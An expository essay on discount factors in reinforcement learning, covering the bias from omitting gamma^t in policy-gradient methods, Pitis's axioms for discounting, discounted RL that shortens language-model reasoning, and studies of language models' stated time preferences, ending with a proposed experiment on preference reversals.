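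Suppose the two states in the example alternate forever. The next table shows each rule's discounted value (γ = 0.5) in each state and its average reward per step.

| Rule | Value in the first state | Value in the second state | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 6.67 | 13.33 | 5.0 |
| Always b | 11.33 | 10.67 | 5.5 |

Neither rule is better in both states, so to compare them the designer has to decide how much weight to give each state. Naik and colleagues reject weighting only the starting state, because an agent that runs for a very long time may never return to it. If the designer instead weights each state by how often the agent visits it, the average discounted value is 10 for a and 11 for b. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives the average rewards per step, 5 and 5.5.

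This equality holds for every γ below 1, so with these weights the discount factor does not change which policy is best. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise the average reward directly.

Their title claims more than the argument shows if it is taken to cover all discounted reinforcement learning. In tasks with separate episodes, every policy can be scored by its expected discounted sum of rewards from the start of an episode, so a best available policy can be defined. The same may be possible in a continuing task if the designer is willing to favour the starting state. Without that choice, training a network with a fixed γ leaves open which of two imperfect policies the agent should prefer. This gap in the objective is different from a preference reversal over time.

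### The missing γ^t

Some common training methods have a related problem even when the designer has stated a clear goal. Policy-gradient methods use a network that gives each action a probability. They repeatedly adjust its parameters in the direction that should increase the expected discounted sum from the start of an episode. The correct direction is

E[Σ γ^t · ψ_t · Q(s_t, a_t)]

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode and ψ_t is the change in the parameters that makes the action at step t more likely. The discount factor appears twice in this formula. Inside Q, it reduces the weight of the rewards that follow a decision. The factor γ^t reduces the weight of the decision itself if it comes late in the episode.

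Many programs leave out γ^t. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, showed that several popular methods did so, although their designers had claimed to follow the correct direction. These methods give a decision late in the episode as much weight as an early one. This has a practical benefit, because with γ = 0.99 the missing factor would be about 0.007 at step 500, and the agent would learn very little from anything that happened late in a long game. Thomas worked out corrected methods but thought them impractical unless the designer needed to maximise the discounted sum.

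Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the shortened update doesn't, in general, follow the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent has to make the right choice in two successive states to earn a reward of 1. If p and q are the probabilities of the two right choices, the discounted value is γpq. The correct update increases p in proportion to γq and q in proportion to γp. Without γ^t, the update increases q in proportion to p instead.

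Nota and Thomas prove the result by comparing second derivatives, but adding up the updates along two routes between the same policies also shows it. If the update followed the slope of some score, the total would be the same by any route. Suppose p and q both start near 0 and end near 1. Raising p first adds almost nothing, and then raising q adds 1. Raising q first also adds almost nothing, but then raising p adds only γ. The totals agree only if γ = 1, so when γ is less than 1 the update does not follow the slope of any score.

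A second example shows that this can do real harm. The agent makes two choices, and the same parameter controls both. Action 1 brings a reward of 1 at the first choice, and −2 followed by 100 at the second. Action 2 brings −1 at the first choice, and 2 followed by −100 at the second. Action 1 is better whether the agent cares only about the first reward or about the total.

With γ = 0, the correct update counts only the first choice and makes action 1 more likely. The shortened update weights both choices equally but uses only the immediate reward of each. Action 1 is better by 2 at the first choice and worse by 4 at the second, so the update makes action 2 more likely. The agent ends up with the worst possible policy, which has a first reward of −1 and a total of −99. Nota and Thomas write that similar examples exist for discount factors of 0.99 or higher if episodes are long enough.

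They also examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO and A3C. All eight left out the factor, and only one of the papers that introduced them mentioned this. The proof doesn't apply directly to all of these algorithms, since some also reuse old data, limit the size of each update or reward random behaviour. The shortened update is harmless in some environments, such as those where each episode has only one step.

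### What the shortened update achieves

When the policy can choose separately in each state, leaving γ^t out of the update does little harm. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that the update without γ^t still reaches the best discounted value, provided the agent visits every relevant state. In each state, the update favours the actions that are best from there on, so the missing factor changes how fast the agent learns there but not which action is best. The update without γ^t can be faster than the correct one, depending on how often the best policy visits each state.

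Leaving out γ^t treats each decision as if it were made at time zero. For an exponential agent, this changes only how much each state counts when states share parameters, and leaves the ranking of actions within each state the same.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives an example in which two states share a policy parameter. At each step the agent takes action 0 or 1, and its action becomes the next state. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0. Action 1 gives a reward of −3/4 in state 0 and 1/4 in state 1. The agent starts in state 0 and chooses action 1 with the same probability p in both states.

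With γ = 1/2, always choosing action 1 costs 0.75 at first and then brings later rewards worth 0.25, so the agent should never choose it. But its average reward is 1/4 per step, compared with nothing for always choosing action 0. The formulas in the example show where each goal starts to favour a higher p:

| What the agent follows | Pushes p upwards when p is above |
|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.375 |
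| Shortened update | 0.5 |
| Discounted value from the start | 0.75 |

The shortened update therefore moves an agent that starts with p = 0.6 towards always choosing action 1, while the correct update moves it towards never choosing action 1. At p = 0.4, the shortened update moves the agent towards action 0, although a small increase in p would raise its average reward, so the shortened update follows neither goal.

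Researchers disagree about which goal the shortened methods fit better. Thomas argued that they suit average reward better than discounted reward. However, as *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) explains, his proof that they follow the average reward assumes that the policy doesn't affect how often the agent visits each state, which is seldom true. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) identifies the same gap. The shortened update accounts for how a policy change alters the value of each state, but not for how it alters which states the agent reaches.

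*A Deeper Look* also offers a different reading, in which the designer wants the highest undiscounted total. The error then comes from the discount inside Q, not from the missing γ^t, and the designer accepts that discount because it makes learning easier. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) takes this view and shows that the resulting bias is at most proportional to 1 − γ.

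Wang and colleagues find a similar limit for the discounted goal. Outside the case of separate choices, the difference between the shortened update's direction and the correct one shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. The two limits are compatible because the discounted and undiscounted goals converge as γ approaches 1. In their experiments with neural networks on three small tasks, agents trained with the two updates generally behaved more alike as γ rose. At lower γ, agents trained with the shortened update sometimes learned faster.

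So a high γ makes the lack of a fixed goal less serious, but a designer can't infer the agent's time preference from the γ in the training script. The missing factor doesn't make the agent's preferences reverse over time, because the agent still discounts the rewards that follow each decision with the same γ. But it has no fixed rule for trading a gain in one state against a loss in another.

### A low score is not a reversal

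Designers more often complain that a discounted agent scores badly on the total reward they care about. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses between 10 units immediately and 200 units four steps later. With γ = 0.4, the 200 units are worth 5.12, so the agent takes the 10. With γ = 0.5, they are worth 12.5, so it waits.

The agent with γ = 0.4 loses 190 units by the designer's standard because it weights future rewards differently than the designer does. Its preferences are still consistent over time, as they are for any agent with a constant γ, however impatient. A hyperbolic agent might earn more in total while repeatedly abandoning its own plans.

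Raising γ can remedy this. Naik and colleagues explain that in any given environment, the best discounted policy also earns the highest average reward once γ exceeds a critical value. But that value depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the designer usually doesn't know beforehand, and learning becomes less stable as γ approaches 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* found that changing the reward function while keeping the default γ of 0.99 made learning more effective than raising γ further.

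An agent that maximises average reward has no discount factor to set. It also has no reason to prefer 10 units today to 10 units next year, since neither changes its average over an endless future. This indifference to timing suits ongoing tasks, such as controlling a warehouse, better than tasks with a deadline, such as catching a plane.

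## Does the discount used in training become the trained system's own time preference?

A designer sets the discount factor γ in an agent's training objective. Whether the trained agent discounts future rewards by the same γ depends partly on what kind of agent training produced.

A value-based agent, such as the Atari players in the earlier sections, takes the action with the highest discounted value, so γ influences every decision.

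A policy network trained by policy-gradient methods doesn't compare values when it acts. Many training methods use value estimates to decide which actions to strengthen, but the finished policy runs without them, so the discount factor γ affects its choices only through the habits it learned in training. Suppose every training task offers 10 units now or 16 in three days. Training favours waiting whenever γ is above 0.855, so networks trained with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 both learn to wait. Later they meet a choice between 10 units now and 16 in ten days. The 16 units are worth 5.58 at γ = 0.9 and 14.47 at γ = 0.99, so waiting is better only at γ = 0.99. But neither network was trained to treat the new choice differently from the old one. Both may have learned simply to pick the larger number, in which case both will wait.

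A value-based agent can also misjudge unfamiliar tasks, because its value estimates for them are extrapolations. In either case, the γ in the training script is weak evidence of how the agent will choose in situations that training didn't cover.

### Is γ a preference at all?

One tradition treats discounting as part of having rational preferences. According to Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans was the first, in 1960, to derive a discounted sum from general conditions on preferences over time.

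Pitis does the same for reinforcement learning, with seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of choice under risk. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between two policies that lead to the same course of events. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its plans in the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The seventh requires that what happens after step n matter less and less as n grows. From these it follows that the value U of taking action a in state s, and then following policy π, is

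U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, π(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation with a multiplier Γ that can vary between states and actions. Γ can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Agents with a single fixed γ satisfy all seven axioms, and so do many agents whose multiplier varies.

Pitis gives an example of reasonable preferences that a fixed γ can't express. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50, and routes with jumps have other values. If a designer uses γ = 0.9 and chooses rewards that give the best routes their correct values, the agent values staying high at −30 and staying in the middle at −20, so it wrongly prefers the middle path to the high one.

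Suppose, for example, that the best route from the high path is worth 70, and staying there one step longer before taking it lowers the total to 60. With γ = 0.9, the reward for that extra step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and −3 at every step forever is worth −30. If the figures for the middle path are 80 and 70, the reward is −2 and staying forever is worth −20. With a fixed γ, the loss from a short delay therefore determines the loss from an endless one. A separate multiplier for each path removes the problem. With a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5 on the high path, a delay of one step gives 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying forever gives 50, as it should.

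Pitis also proves a result that supports the other position, the practitioners' view of γ as a tuning setting. For any γ below 1, there is a reward function that keeps the same policy optimal and leaves the value of each action unchanged, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is waiting for a reward of 16 units three days away. Its values on the four days are 11.66, 12.96, 14.4 and 16. A designer who prefers γ = 0.5 can instead give rewards of 5.18, 5.76 and 6.4 on the three days of waiting and 16 at the end. Discounted at 0.5, these rewards are also worth 11.66 on the first day. Someone who knew only that γ is 0.5 would call the second agent very impatient, but it is exactly as willing to wait as the first.

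γ expresses a preference only together with a particular reward function. Its value also depends on the length of a step, just as an annual interest rate is higher than the equivalent monthly one. Pitis points out that small changes in γ matter. Raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant, endless stream of rewards worth over 10 per cent more.

The axioms don't settle whether a trained system adopts the training discount as its own time preference, because the derivation assumes consistency over time. They describe how to represent the preferences of an agent that is already rational. To find out what a trained network prefers, someone has to offer it choices and see which it picks.

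### What discounting does in language-model training

A language model is a network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict human text, which involves no rewards and so no discount factor. They then often use reinforcement learning to make its answers more accurate.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form of this second stage. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. When the model finishes its response, a program checks the answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Responses usually have a length limit. With γ = 1, the expected sum of rewards is the probability of a correct answer, so there is no obvious need for a discount. This undiscounted objective is the baseline in the paper's experiments,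 which use group relative policy optimization.

They then add a discount to make the model reason more briefly, since long reasoning costs time and computing power. The score of a whole response becomes

γ^K · (reward for correctness) + (reward for formatting)

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. When γ is close to 1, a correct answer with K reasoning tokens scores about 1 − (1 − γ) · K, so the discount acts as a small fee per token.

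Whether discounting reduces accuracy depends on the size of γ. Suppose a model is right 65 per cent of the time if it reasons for 500 tokens and 64 per cent of the time if it reasons for 400. With γ = 0.9999, the discounted scores are 0.618 and 0.615, so training favours the more accurate option. With γ = 0.999, they are 0.394 and 0.429, so training favours the shorter one. Ayoub and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible policies, every γ above some threshold below 1 favours the most accurate policies and, among these, the ones that succeed in the fewest steps. They find a suitable γ by lowering it until accuracy on the training problems begins to fall.

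| Model and test | Correct, undiscounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Correct, discounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.06% | 218 | 91.07% | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder problems (MATH) | 64.80% | 491 | 64.55% | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 competition | 14.00% | 1,264 | 19.33% | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.91% | 1,060 | 35.67% | 708 |

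The equal accuracy is partly a result of selection, because Ayoub and colleagues kept only discounted settings that matched the undiscounted training accuracy, so the main finding is the shorter reasoning. They left formatting and the final answer undiscounted after a discount on the whole response had lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 per cent. Under that discount, the model sometimes dropped required tags or zeros from the end of long numbers.

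These experiments cover models of modest size. They don't reveal which discount, if any, the developers of the largest commercial models use.

### Why a token is not a day

A per-token discount does not apply to days or years. If a user asks a model to choose between $100 today and $110 in a month, either answer takes a few tokens. The month is part of the question and adds no steps to the episode, so training with γ = 0.999 favors the $100 no more than training with γ = 1 does.

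Converting a per-token discount into clock time gives absurd results. At 50 tokens per second, a γ of 0.9999 per token would halve the weight of a reward every 139 seconds, which would imply that the model cares almost nothing about tomorrow. The mismatch between tokens and clock time remains when a model works as an agent on long tasks. If it starts a test that runs overnight and then reads the result, the night may take up fewer tokens than a paragraph of reasoning.

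A token discount could still affect answers about money indirectly. In several experiments, models chose differently when they reasoned before answering, so a model that has learned to reason less might also seem more or less patient. Researchers could check this by giving the same questions about money to two copies of a model, one trained with a discount and one without. None of the time-preference studies discussed below makes this comparison.

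### Asking language models to wait for money

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants paid in tokens, an imaginary currency. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum one to 36 months after that, at interest rates from 5 to 200 per cent a year, with prompts in 22 languages. GPT-3.5 took the later sum 22 per cent of the time, but its choices didn't respond to the interest rate, so no discount curve describes them. GPT-4's choices did respond. It took the later sum 16 per cent of the time, or 34.5 per cent when it had to explain its reasoning first.

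They fitted an exponential curve to GPT-4's answers. In its direct answers, a token a year later was worth 31 to 37 per cent of a token now, depending on the group of languages. With reasoning, it was worth 40 to 45 per cent. The studies of people that they cite imply more than 50 per cent.

In *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), nine models chose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 later, with delays from one month to 50 years. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave answers coherent enough to analyse. Four of the others sometimes preferred $0 now to some money later. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo very well (R² of 0.99 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit) and Gemini less well (0.57). All three discounted more steeply than people in an earlier experiment. But Ross and colleagues didn't fit an exponential curve for comparison, so the good fit doesn't show that the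 models' discounting was hyperbolic.

Later studies mostly found more patience. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek how much money in one year, and in ten years, would be as good as $100 today. They asked each model each question 100 times and compared the median answers with those of people in 53 countries. They used the two amounts to compute the β and the long-run discount factor of a quasi-hyperbolic curve. Both were higher for the models than for almost every country.

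They also report that several models had a long-run factor above 1, which would mean these models value a reward more the later it comes. The medians they list don't support this. Their formula gives a factor above 1 only if a model's ten-year amount is lower than its one-year amount, but the highest one-year median was $110 and the lowest ten-year median was $150.

At least some of the models were probably doing a textbook interest calculation. The median answers of the seven models were $105 for one year and $259 for ten. At 10 per cent compound interest, $100 grows to $110 in one year, which was the highest one-year answer, and to $259 in ten. If a model used 5 per cent for one year and 10 per cent for ten, the formula would give a β of 1.05 because the rate changed, even though the model had no special attitude to the present.

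Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. On a standard 27-choice questionnaire, the model's hyperbolic k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, a payment loses half its value when delayed by about 77 days for a typical person and by more than 200 days for the model. Reasoning before answering made the 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but the 8-billion-parameter version more patient.

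Such questionnaires always produce a value of k, even when the model's answers don't depend sensibly on time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore also asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for someone who needed a result within one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum 47 to 53 per cent of the time, mostly because it favoured one position in the list. Of the 30 models they tested, only the strongest, including GPT-5.4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. The smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

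*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a similar problem using a grid of payment amounts and delays. For most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, the fitted probability of choosing the later payment didn't vary with the delay and the premium in the regular way that discounting predicts.

### What these answers can show about reversals

All of these are stated answers. The model receives no money, and no time passes for it between the two dates. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model would do what it says.

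| Study | When the sooner payment comes | Patience compared with people | Can it show a reversal across delays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | In a month | Lower | No |
| Ross and colleagues | Now | Lower | Only by inference from the curve |
| Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok | Now | Higher | Only by inference from the curve |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Now | Higher | Only by inference from the curve |

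Goli and Singh put the sooner payment a month away to keep present bias out of their results. In the other three studies, the sooner payment was always immediate. Those studies can estimate how steeply a discount curve falls, but they didn't include choices between the same two payments moved into the future.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more direct test, based on Rubinstein's work, of whether a model's preference reverses when both rewards are delayed. The model rates on a seven-point scale how strongly it prefers a small immediate reward or a larger one slightly later, then answers the same question with both rewards far in the future.

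None of these studies tests for a reversal over time, because none repeats its questions about the same dated payments at a later date. Rios-Sialer and colleagues include multi-turn conversations and agentic tasks among their directions for future work.

### Three explanations

Models may imitate what people write, and some evidence fits this. Goli and Singh found GPT-4 more patient in languages that don't require a future tense, such as German and Mandarin, and earlier research had found the same difference among human speakers. GPT-4 also cited urgent needs as a reason to take money early, though it has no such needs. But if models only imitated people, we would expect them to be about as patient as people, and they have been both clearly less and clearly more patient. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok propose a narrower version, that models imitate the people whom companies pay to rate their answers,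 many of whom are in East Africa. In their study, the models' answers most resembled those of Tanzanians, but only three of the 14 questions concerned time.

Models may also know the right answer from textbooks. The $259 is a good example, and the improvement in the strongest models' handling of deadlines also fits this explanation. A model that recognises a discounting question can compute interest or reproduce the hyperbola that psychologists report. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original studies to make recognition less likely, but they concede they can't rule out memorised answers. If models are drawing on what they know, their answers measure that knowledge and may be weak evidence of what they would do in a task that doesn't look like an exam question.

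The remaining possibility is a real disposition, which should appear across tasks and wordings and affect the model's actions. The best evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, where Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that certain middle and upper layers carry information about time horizons and that altering activity in these layers changes the model's choices. In one test, adding a fixed pattern of activity in layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. The model's preference also stayed stable when they swapped the order of the options in prompts that mentioned no deadline.

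This shows that the network has some internal representation of short-term and long-term options, but not that the model discounts, since a network needs the same representation to understand a question about time. The model's failure with deadlines also counts against a settled preference, as does the fact that reasoning had the opposite effect in a larger model from the same family. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that reasoning models chose later options when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A helpful assistant should adapt to its user in this way, which makes it harder to tell what the model itself prefers.

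For money questions, the textbook explanation seems to best fit recent capable models, and a mixture of imitation and sensitivity to wording seems to best fit weaker ones. No study has connected any of these answers to a discount factor used in training.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would use rewards that affect the agent, such as points that count towards the score it was trained to raise. The task would last many days or steps, and the agent would have other work to do while it waited. On day 0, it would learn that it can have 10 points on day 10 or 16 on day 13. It would state its preference, and the experimenter would offer to remove the 10-point option for a fee. On day 10, it would choose from its remaining options.

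In the forestalling test, only an agent that foresees its own reversal should pay. Naive and exponential agents would both refuse, but only the naive agent would then switch.

The experiment needs several controls. Some agents should be able to pay a fee that removes no option, as in Ainslie's experiment with pigeons, in case they pay because the offer sounds responsible. Some should see a record of their earlier choice and others not, since a language model that reads its own plan may stick to it just to be consistent. The experimenters should also reverse the order of the options, use unfamiliar rewards that don't resemble those in psychology questionnaires, and repeat the task so that agents can learn what they usually do on day 10. Random errors would make agents switch towards the 16 points as well as towards the 10, so evidence of a reversal requires clearly more switches in one direction.

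Researchers could test whether γ carries over by training copies of the same system with different discount factors and giving them this choice in a setting unlike their training tasks. If the discount becomes a preference, copies trained with γ = 0.8 per day should take the 10 points and those trained with 0.9 should wait. If γ only helped to select habits, the copies might all choose alike, or differ in ways unrelated to γ. For language models, the training would also need rewards separated by real delays, because discounting per token doesn't expose them to any.
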